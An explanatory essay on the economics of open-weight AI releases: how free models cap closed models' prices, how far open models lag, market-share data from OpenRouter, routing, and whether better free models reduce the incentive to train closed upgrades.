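# How open-weight AI releases affect the incentive to train closed frontier models

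## Open weights, closed models and the cost of training

A large language model produces text, code and other output in response to a prompt. Its abilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or *weights*. The developer sets them during training by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, which is very expensive for frontier models. Some developers keep the weights of their models private (closed models) and recover the cost by selling access. Others put the weights online for anyone to download (open-weight models). As of December 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model, by one measure of general ability. A company about to pay for training a new closed model therefore has to consider how long it will have before a similar model is free to download, and what it can charge after that.

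### Open weights, closed models and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Customers send requests through an app or an API (a way for one program to call another) and pay a subscription or a fee for each use.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes the freedom to modify the weights in its definition of an open model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall an open model after release. AISI's concern is safety, but this also matters commercially. A developer can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but cannot do either with weights that other people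 already hold, so every later closed model has to compete with the free one.

Open-weight releases disclose less than open-source ones. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which for AI also requires an account of the training data. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, also from the Initiative, treats open weights and "Open Source AI" as separate categories. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them meets the training-data requirement. A public consortium in Switzerland published its model's weights, data and training code together, but such full releases are rare among models that compete with closed ones.

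An open-weight model's licence matters more for prices than whether its training data is released. A business can run a model without knowing what data it was trained on, but it can't sell the model to others if the licence forbids that. The research group Epoch AI sorts open-weight models into "unrestricted" and "restricted use", with Z.ai's GLM-5 in the first class and Google's Gemma 4 in the second.

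### A large bill before the first sale

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, in advance, regardless of how many customers it attracts. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of about $79 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments. Users get the open-weight Llama model free, but Meta still had to pay to train it.

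Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and spending has since grown much larger. Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The same chips also serve customers, so that sum is not the price of a model, but it does show how much future revenue a closed developer now counts on. The revenue has come so far, and by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

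Serving is the second cost. Each request occupies chips and uses electricity, so the total grows with use. Sellers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and quote prices per million tokens. If a developer spends *F* on training, pays *c* to serve a million tokens, charges *p* for them and sells *q* million, then

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*.

In a hypothetical case, a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to serve, and the developer charges $10 per million tokens. Each million tokens sold leaves $8 towards the training cost, so the developer breaks even after selling 125 trillion tokens. If competition pushes the price down to $4, the margin falls to $2 and the developer must sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. At a price of $2, the developer never recovers the training cost, however much it sells.

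This problem is worse because the developer pays for training before it can sell the model. Once it has spent the $1 billion, any price above $2 is better than selling nothing, so in a price war it will accept prices that do not repay the training run. It would not have started the run if it had expected those prices. The decision to train therefore depends on the prices the developer expects after training, and an open-weight release can change those expectations before the new model exists.

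### Why outside hosts push prices down

Few users of an open-weight model run it themselves. Mozilla reports that the best model that can run on a single server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below. Users who want the strongest open models mostly rent them from a hosting company. Epoch AI's list of tested models, for example, includes Z.ai's GLM-4.7 hosted by Together and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks.

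A host has no training bill, so its *F* in the formula above is close to zero and it makes money at any price above *c*. Suppose one host charges $6 per million tokens for a model that costs $2 to serve. A second host with the same weights can charge $5.50 and take the customers. The first can then cut its price to $5. Neither has a reason to stop cutting until the price is near $2, plus whatever return the hardware needs. According to Taboga, this happened with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. The cost of renting chips set a bound on the price of serving it, which no single vendor could control.

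Several things hold this tendency back. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and customers pay for both. The publisher can also sell the model for a while before releasing the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. No other host could undercut it during those twelve days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the launch price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

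The price of a token is also an imperfect guide to the price of a finished task, since some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was listed at 30% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But running the whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, a ratio of 43%. Taboga attributes the difference to Kimi K3's longer output, which came to about 130 million tokens over the tests, compared with 63 million for the median model.

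Revenue figures are consistent with thin margins. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of AI use but 4% of the revenue. On those shares, closed models bring in around twelve times as much revenue per unit of use as open models. Part of that gap would exist without price competition, because a company running a downloaded model on its own machines pays no AI seller.

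### Who publishes and who sells

Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the field in December 2026. Among US platform companies, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Nvidia, whose main business is selling AI chips, publishes the Nemotron family of open-weight models. These companies make their money in different ways, which helps explain why they give models away.

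The main sellers of closed models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a review of 2025, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models through APIs, far fewer than the number of open-weight developers.

The terms "open" and "closed" describe models better than companies, because several companies release both kinds. Google sells access to Gemini but publishes the weights of Gemma. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it began selling GPT-5. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but made Qwen3-Max available only through an API. Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

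### How far open models trail

The *lag* between closed and open-weight models is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level of capability after a closed model first reaches it. The *capability gap* is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a single date. A customer choosing a model today cares about the gap, but an investor in a training run cares more about the lag, because it measures how long the developer can sell a given level of capability before a free model matches it.

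Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, so the capability gap was 31 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

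Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it rose to 93, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open release arrives, and then it drops. A figure taken on release day therefore understates how far open models typically trail, and one taken just before the next release overstates it.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI avoided that problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. They found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and an average of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed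 one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If they had replaced this lenient rule with one requiring a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

Mozilla's September 2026 report repeats Epoch's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months, and adds its own estimate of 4.4 months. Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. A model 4.4 months behind on that trend handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 4.4/5.5, or 1.74, which is the ratio Mozilla gives. The agreement with Epoch lends the estimate some support, though Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also found that the length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9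 months, and the lag would shrink if that continued.

The measured lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October comparison by their Epoch colleagues Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, who used a version of the index built from security tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

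Lee and Barry published before Kimi's weights were available, which could explain part of the difference from Raschka's three months, but probably not all of it. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Kimi's weights were released in November, a lag of about five months. Raschka's general index put the same model 64 days behind on that date, so the choice of test alone can more than double the measured lag.

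The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether developers can see the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public benchmarks, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

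A closed developer cannot assume that open models lag by the same amount on every task. Customers who wanted web-page code could already get it from Kimi K3, which took first place in a blind vote among developers on its debut. There was more reason to pay for a closed model for expert office work, because Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on that work, which by the usual formula means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

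### Payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

Economists study decisions like these with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is what a player ends up with from a given combination of choices. For a closed developer it is mostly profit. In this invented example, in billions of dollars, a developer can spend 4 on training a new model or keep selling its present one:

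| | No open release | Open release; new model stays far ahead | Open release; new model barely ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from a new model | 10 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Payoff from training (revenue minus 4) | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Payoff from keeping the present model | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from training | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

A *belief* is the probability a player assigns to something it can't observe. If the developer thinks the first and last columns are equally likely, its expected gain from training is half of 2 plus half of −0.5, or 0.75, so it trains. If it thinks the last column has a 90% chance and the first has 10%, its expected gain is −0.25, so it doesn't train.

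The publisher of the open model is also a player. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the publisher does better by publishing than by holding back, whatever the closed developer does, and the last column describes the market, then "publish" and "keep the present model" form an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for customers or for either company.

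The game has *incomplete information* if some player does not know a fact that determines another player's payoffs or options. The publisher can tell whether the second or the third column will apply, but the closed developer may not know how good the publisher's unreleased model is, and so can't tell.

A free rival lowers a closed developer's profits, but it makes training less worthwhile only if it reduces the payoff from training more than the payoff from standing still. In both of the table's right-hand columns, an open release reduces the payoff from training, but it also reduces the payoff from standing still. In the middle column the two reductions are equal, so the developer trains exactly as before.

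## What a closed model can charge when a free one exists

A customer who can use an open-weight model for free will buy a closed one only if it is better, and will pay no more than the improvement is worth. The LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024) turns this idea into a formula for a closed developer's revenue.

### The price ceiling

Let *f*(*x*) be the value, in dollars a day, that one customer gets from a model that cost *x* to train. The best free model cost *x*, and a closed developer has spent a larger sum, *y*. A customer who uses the free model gains *f*(*x*) and pays nothing. A customer who buys the closed model at price *p* gains *f*(*y*) − *p*. The customer buys only if *f*(*y*) − *p* is at least *f*(*x*), so the seller can charge at most

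*p* = *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*).

With *n* customers over *m* days, the most the developer can take in is

revenue = *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

Suppose a closed model costs $300 million to train, is worth $10 a day to each of a million customers, and sells for 100 days:

| Value of the free model, per day | Highest price, per day | Revenue over 100 days | Revenue minus training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
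| No free model | $10 | $1,000 million | $700 million |
| $6 | $4 | $400 million | $100 million |
| $8 | $2 | $200 million | −$100 million |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | −$300 million |

The training run can lose money even if the free model is still worse than the closed one. Once the free model is worth more than $7 a day, the developer can't recover its $300 million. These figures apply to a developer that would otherwise have nothing to sell. The calculation is different for one that already sells a good model and is considering an upgrade.

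The most a developer can charge for a closed model depends on how useful the free model is, regardless of what the free one cost to train. According to Taboga, training the base model behind DeepSeek R1 cost about $5.6 million, a small fraction of the estimate for GPT-4. R1 still limits prices as much as a more expensive free model of the same quality would.

The formula assumes that running a model costs nothing, that all customers are alike, that there is only one closed seller, and that the free model is a perfect substitute, so customers care only about *f* and the price. All four assumptions are false. Some raise the calculated price ceiling and others lower it.

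### The cost of running a model

Even a free model costs money to run. Suppose a host charges *h* a day to run the free model, and the closed developer spends *c* a day serving each customer. The customer now compares *f*(*y*) − *p* with *f*(*x*) − *h*. The ceiling on *p* rises to *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) + *h*, and at that price the developer keeps *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) + *h* − *c*.

If the free model is worth $6 and both *h* and *c* are $1, the closed seller can charge $5 instead of $4, but its margin is still $4. If the closed model is larger and costs $3 to serve, the margin falls to $2. Leaving out running costs therefore has little effect on the calculated margin when the two models cost about the same to run and hosts charge close to cost.

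Hosts of open-weight models compete hard. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Sixteen hosts offered the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

Competition has not pushed every host's price down to cost, though. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that hosts often charge very different prices for the same open-weight model, and that faster hosts tend to charge more. A customer who needs speed pays a higher hosting price *h*, so the closed seller can charge that customer a little more.

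### Customers with different needs

Now suppose half of the million customers gain $7 a day from using the closed model instead of the free one, and the other half gain $1. The average gain is still $4. At a price of $7 a day, half the customers buy and the developer earns $350 million over 100 days. At $1 they all buy, but the developer earns only $100 million. The developer therefore does best by charging $7, which earns it less than the $400 million in the table and leaves half the market to the free model.

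Users need different levels of capability for different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues scored the models people used in late 2025 on an index where the best available model scored just above 0.7. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Nine-tenths of all tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, so most users were not buying the most capable model even when they bought a closed one.

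Developers can recover some of the lost revenue by selling several models at different prices, as Anthropic does with Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In the example, a weaker version at $1 a day would bring in another $50 million from the low-value half, provided the customers who would pay $7 don't buy it instead.

### Rival closed sellers

If two closed developers sell identical models worth $10 a day, neither can hold its price at $4, the level above which customers would leave for the free model. They undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of serving, as hosts of the same open-weight model do. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The free model then has no effect on the price, because the two sellers have already pushed it below $4.

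A weaker closed model can also limit what the best one can charge. Suppose the best closed model is worth $10 to a customer, a second closed model $9 and the free model $6, and all three cost nothing to run. The second seller would rather cut its price almost to zero than lose the customer, so the leader can charge only about $1. If the free model improves from $6 to $8, the leader's price stays at about $1. An open release lowers the price of a closed model only if it gives customers a better alternative than the ones they already had.

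Specialisation stops competition between closed models from driving prices down to cost. A programmer who gets $10 a day of value from one closed model and $7 from another will pay up to $3 a day more for the better one, even if the other is sold at cost. A lawyer may prefer the other model, in which case both sellers have customers who will pay more than cost. jessicata treats each speciality as a separate monopoly and applies the original formula to it. That is accurate only if the rival closed model is no more useful to the programmer than the free one.

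The 2025 market fits this account fairly well. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of work, and that each new Claude Sonnet took its users mainly from the previous Sonnet. Most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale. But a developer can lose its lead in a speciality. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

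Prices moved more in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that average token costs had dropped sharply since mid-May because leading labs were cutting prices to win back customers.

### Why a free model is an imperfect substitute

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and that the weights are only one part of it. A coding agent, for example, also needs tools, access to current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and software that breaks a job into steps, calls the model repeatedly and handles failures. Publishing the weights supplies none of these. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. Other hosts can add capacity once they have the weights, so a shortage of chips protects closed sellers only temporarily.

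Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that will document how it handles their data and accept legal liability. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give them this, though a company that hosts the model may.

Moving to another model is costly too. A company may have connected its current model to internal systems, set up permissions, and written prompts and tests around how the model behaves. If replacing all this takes $200 of staff time per user, and the company expects to keep the new arrangement for 100 days, switching costs $2 per user per day. The closed seller's price ceiling then rises from $4 to $6. If the company also values the seller's support and guarantees at $1 a day, the ceiling rises to $7. The seller can therefore charge for a closed model even when the free one is slightly better.

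This protection applies mainly to existing customers, and it weakens as the possible savings grow. Taboga's example is the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Sellers also give away usage to keep customers from leaving. In July 2026, the head of Pylon, a customer-support company, estimated that one AI vendor had given the company about $1.6 million in free tokens that year (ChinaTechNews, *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*, 2026, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Fortune).

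Trust can raise or lower the most a closed seller can charge. Some buyers avoid Chinese models because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. That is a reason to avoid Moonshot's own servers, but a customer can rent the same weights from an American host. Nagle and Yue heard from organisations that missed this distinction and feared that foreign agents could intercept queries even to a model running on the organisation's own machines. Other buyers distrust the closed laboratories. Mills quotes a speaker at an event held by the software company Palantir who refused to hand years of company knowledge to a frontier model. A closed seller has to charge such a buyer less than *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*).

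### What buyers chose in 2025

The best evidence on how much these protections are worth comes from OpenRouter, where users can easily switch models. Nagle and Yue collected the daily token count and price of every model there from May to September 2025. They took the lowest price any host offered for each model, multiplied prices by tokens to estimate revenue, and matched the models to their benchmark scores.

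Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. On a weekly average, they cost about six times as much as open models. Over the whole summer, their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 for open models. Yet open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

Some customers paid more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both GPQA and a coding test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, customers used open ones 63% to 88% less than closed ones. This is a correlation, and part of it may reflect qualities that the tests miss, such as reliability.

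How long a closed developer can charge extra depends on the reason for the gap. If customers stay because switching is expensive or because they need a supplier they can hold liable, the developer can plan on charging extra for some time. If they stay because they haven't heard of the alternative, the extra revenue could disappear quickly. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) lists both kinds of explanation, and the OpenRouter data cannot separate them.

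Nagle and Yue also estimated that average prices would fall by about 70% if users switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open one was both better and cheaper. They scaled this up to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. In the opposite case, where open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model of equal quality, those users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, partly because developers such as Google already sold small closed models very cheaply. This estimate assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same. If free models keep those prices down, users of closed models would also pay more if the free ones disappeared.

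OpenRouter handled only about 1% of spending on this kind of access. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models companies run on their own machines. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts people more willing than most to use open models, so closed models probably had an even larger share of the wider market.

Even on OpenRouter, open models' share of use is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues chart it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% in December, but elsewhere in the paper they put it consistently below 30%. Nagle and Yue put it between 15% and 30% over the summer. By all these estimates, closed models accounted for most use in 2025.

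### The shift in 2026

A year later, closed models no longer had most of OpenRouter's traffic. Taboga estimated the share held by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in three separate weeks:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four laboratories (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
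| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Nagle and Yue's 80% and Taboga's 23% are not directly comparable, so the 57-point difference between them does not measure how much share closed models lost. Nagle and Yue counted every closed model and averaged over several months. Taboga counted only the closed models of four American companies in single weeks, so the 23% excludes other closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* covers a more recent period than Nagle and Yue and reports that 69.1% of tokens went to open models and 30.9% to closed ones. That split is closer to Nagle and Yue's measure and still shows a very large fall in the closed share.

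The four laboratories' volume grew nearly fortyfold over the same eighteen months. The revenue formula holds *n* fixed, so a lower ceiling always means lower revenue, but in a growing market revenue can rise even as the ceiling falls. If a better free model cuts the ceiling from $4 to $2 while the number of customers triples, revenue rises by half. Cheap open models may cause some of that growth by making it affordable to build products that also call a closed model. Taboga sees a precedent in free web-server software, which helped create demand for commercial databases.

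Token shares also overstate the closed sellers' loss. With 80% of tokens at six times the price, closed models would take 96% of spending, which is what Nagle and Yue found. With 23% of tokens and the same price ratio, they would still take about 64%. The figure for July 2026 could be quite different, because closed developers had cut prices and some newer open models cost more.

Use of OpenRouter has also shifted toward software agents, which sent 79% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may call a model many times to finish one task and reread its earlier work at each call, so much of this traffic is repetitive and suits a cheap model.

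Large companies seem to be adopting open-weight models more slowly than OpenRouter's users. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reported in August that these models were still far from the norm in big firms, and an engineer at the consultancy PwC described experiments but no use at scale. A survey of 260 decision-makers at large American companies, reported by ChinaTechNews, found wider adoption, with 47% saying their firm used a Chinese model for at least one purpose and a fifth reporting extensive use.

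### Paying only for the hard work

Many companies now use both open-weight and closed models, sending routine requests to a cheap one and difficult requests to an expensive one, which the industry calls routing. At Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, Anthropic's Fable plans the work, open-weight models carry it out and OpenAI's Sol reviews the results. The legal company Harvey trained the open-weight GLM-5.2 for its own use and lets it call Fable 5 when a task looks hard. The coding company Cursor priced building a web browser at just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone. Splitting the job between Claude Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer model cut the cost to $1,339, ChinaTechNews reported.

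Model routers cut AT&T's costs for coding and some other tasks by as much as 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). AT&T also aims to stop its bills for staff use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from rising over the next few years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

The savings can be large because an agent sends its instructions and the conversation so far to the model again as input at each step, and only some steps involve a difficult decision. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), an engineer's account of routing his own agents, cites an estimate that input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical session.

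Routing, which means choosing a model for each task, changes the price ceiling because the customer compares models task by task. For example, a customer has 100 tasks a day. The closed model is worth 1 cent more than the free one on each of 90 routine tasks and 31 cents more on each of 10 hard tasks, for a total gain of $4 a day. A customer who has to choose one model for everything will pay up to 4 cents a task. At that price, a customer who can route will use the closed model only for the 10 hard tasks, and the seller's revenue drops from $4 to 40 cents a day.

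The seller can respond by raising the price to 31 cents a task, which brings in $3.10. It can also offer a smaller model for the routine tasks. If that model keeps the 1-cent advantage over the free one, the seller recovers the other 90 cents. Anthropic's prices in July 2026 followed this pattern, with Fable 5 costing twice as much per token as Opus 4.8.

A closed developer can charge 31 cents only while no other closed developer does the hard tasks equally well. Routing makes that price harder to sustain because it reduces the switching costs that used to support it. A company that already sends its requests through a router can change models easily. Mills suggests that this could threaten the leading laboratories' margins, but also quotes the head of Factory AI, a routing company, who says that routers bring those laboratories' models to more users.

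Cutting prices can reduce profit even when it increases use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host cut its price for a model by 10%, token use through that host rose by slightly more than 10%. The host's revenue barely changed, but it had more tokens to serve. Some of the added use probably came from other hosts of the same model, so a market-wide price cut would increase use by less.

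Better free models also reduce the number of tasks worth paying extra for. If a new open release turned five of the customer's ten hard tasks into routine ones, closed sellers could earn at most $2.50 a day from that customer, down from $4.

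## Whether a better free model makes the next upgrade less worth training

A developer that already sells a closed model can skip the next training run and keep selling its current model. The return on an upgrade is therefore the new model's revenue minus what the current model would have earned without the upgrade.

### What an upgrade adds

Suppose the free model cost *x* to train, the closed model now on sale cost *y*, and a better closed model would cost *z*. Over *m* days, *n* customers will pay up to *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) for the present model and *nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) for the new one. jessicata subtracts the first from the second:

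return on the upgrade = *nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)).

The free model has dropped out. As long as it is worse than both closed models, any improvement in it takes the same amount from each. In the following example, a million customers value the present model at $10 a day and the new one at $13, and the period is 100 days:

| Value of the free model, per day | Revenue from the present model | Revenue from the new model | Return on the upgrade |
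|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $400 million | $700 million | $300 million |
| $8 | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| $10 | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| $11 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| $12 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

If the new model costs $250 million to train, the developer should train it in each of the first three rows, even though the free model reduces its existing revenue to zero by the third. Once the free model is worth more than $10, the old model has no revenue left to lose, so each further dollar of free value reduces only the new model's revenue and lowers the return on training it by $100 million.

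A newcomer with no model to sell has no such protection. Its return is all of the new model's revenue, which falls from $700 million to $300 million as the free model's value rises from $6 to $10. A closed developer that has fallen behind the free model is even worse off, because an upgrade that only matches the free model earns nothing. Open releases therefore discourage newcomers and trailing developers before they discourage the leader.

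### When the free model will overtake the old one

Free models keep improving, so a developer has to consider the one it will face later. Suppose the free model stays at *x* for *k* days and then improves to *x*′, which is better than *y* but worse than *z*. Without the upgrade, the developer earns *nk*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) in the first *k* days and nothing afterwards. With it, the developer earns *nk*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) and then *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)). The difference is

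return on the upgrade = *nk*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)) + *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)).

The upgrade's daily gain per customer is *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*) until the free model overtakes the developer's old one, then falls to *f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′). If the free model jumps from $6 to $11 on day 40, the upgrade adds $3 a day per customer for 40 days and $2 a day for the next 60. The total across all customers is $240 million, which no longer covers the $250 million training run. The developer makes this calculation before it trains, so a credible announcement of a better open model can lead it to cancel the run before the open model exists.

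jessicata concludes from these cases that better open releases either reduce the incentive to train a better closed model or leave it unchanged. She finds this unsurprising, because intellectual property law exists to reward people for producing intellectual property, and free content makes that property less valuable.

The effect also depends on the size of the planned upgrade. A free model worth $11 a day reduces the gain from any upgrade worth more than that by $1 a day. That is a third of the gain from moving from $10 to $13, but only a tenth of the gain from moving from $10 to $20. A developer facing strong open models therefore has more reason to give up small upgrades than large ones.

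### Replacing old income and escaping a rival

The opposing view is that a firm with comfortable profits has little reason to improve its product unless it faces competition. A classic version is Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). As *Product Innovation Incentives* restates the result, a monopolist safe from rivals gains less from a patentable improvement in its production process than a competitive firm would. Some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making, which economists call the replacement effect.

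In the table, a better free model leaves the return on an upgrade unchanged at $300 million, because it takes as much revenue from the new model as from the old one. When the free model is worth $6, the new model earns $700 million, of which $400 million replaces existing revenue. When the free model is worth $10, the new model earns $300 million, all of it new, because the old model has no revenue left to replace.

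Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares markets where one firm sells the new product and the old one is sold by that same firm, a single rival or many competitors. In its model, the incentive to innovate is always weaker when many competitors sell the old product than when the innovator sells both. An open-weight model offered by many hosts is close to that competitive case, so the result supports jessicata's conclusion. It is slightly stronger than hers because her formula gives no loss when the free model only equals the old closed one.

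Competition between closed developers, by contrast, can increase the return on an upgrade. Suppose two of them sell models worth $10 a day when the free model is worth $6, and each has half of the million customers. If they avoid undercutting each other, both can charge $4 a day and earn $200 million over 100 days. An upgrade to $13 lets one of them charge its own customers $7 and earn $350 million, a return of $150 million. If they instead compete until the price reaches zero, each earns nothing before the upgrade. The one that upgrades can then charge everyone $3 and earn $300 million, which is twice the return because the upgrade also lets it escape the price competition.

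*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) built this escape effect into a model of whole industries. In the model, competition encourages innovation among equally advanced firms but discourages it among firms that have fallen behind, because it reduces the profit they would earn by catching up. More competition also leaves fewer industries with equally advanced firms, so the discouraging effect eventually dominates. The model therefore predicts that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. British firms' US patents fitted this pattern.

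An open release is hard to place on that curve. Between two closed developers that have already competed their prices down to cost, the free model changes nothing. If the two developers instead avoid undercutting each other, a free model that improves from $6 to $8 lowers their earnings by the same amount with or without the upgrade, so the return on the upgrade stays at $150 million. The escape effect explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google push each other to train, but it doesn't imply that a free model adds to that pressure.

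Switching costs give a developer a reason to finish an upgrade before a better free model arrives, even if that model will make the upgrade less valuable. Suppose moving to another model costs a customer the equivalent of $2 a day, and the free model's value to the customer will jump from $6 to $12.50 a day on day 40. Customers would then leave the developer's current model, worth $10 a day, even if the developer charged nothing for it. If an upgrade worth $13 a day is ready in time, they stay and pay up to $2.50 a day, or $150 million over the remaining 60 days. If it arrives after they have left, its 50-cent advantage is too small to bring them back, and the developer loses all $150 million. The total return on upgrading at once is $270 million, compared with $300 million had the free model not improved.

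### When customers differ

When customers differ in what they would pay, a developer must choose how many to serve. If the free model improves by an amount worth a dollar a day to each customer, the developer loses a dollar a day on every customer it keeps. A better free model therefore lowers the return on an upgrade if the new model would serve more customers than the old one, and raises it if the new model would serve fewer.

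Suppose, for example, that all 100 million customers value the present model at $10, while half value the new one at $20 and the other half at $10.50. If a free model is worth $6 to them, the developer can charge $4 for the present model and earn $400 million. It earns the most from the new model, $700 million, by charging $14 and selling only to the half who value it at $20. The return on the upgrade is therefore $300 million. If the free model improves to $8, the present model earns $200 million and the new one $600 million, so the return rises to $400 million.

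That result no longer holds if the developer keeps selling the old model alongside the new one, as Anthropic does. It can then sell the old model to the half of customers who don't want to pay for the new one, and the upgrade adds $500 million whether the free model is worth $6 or $8.

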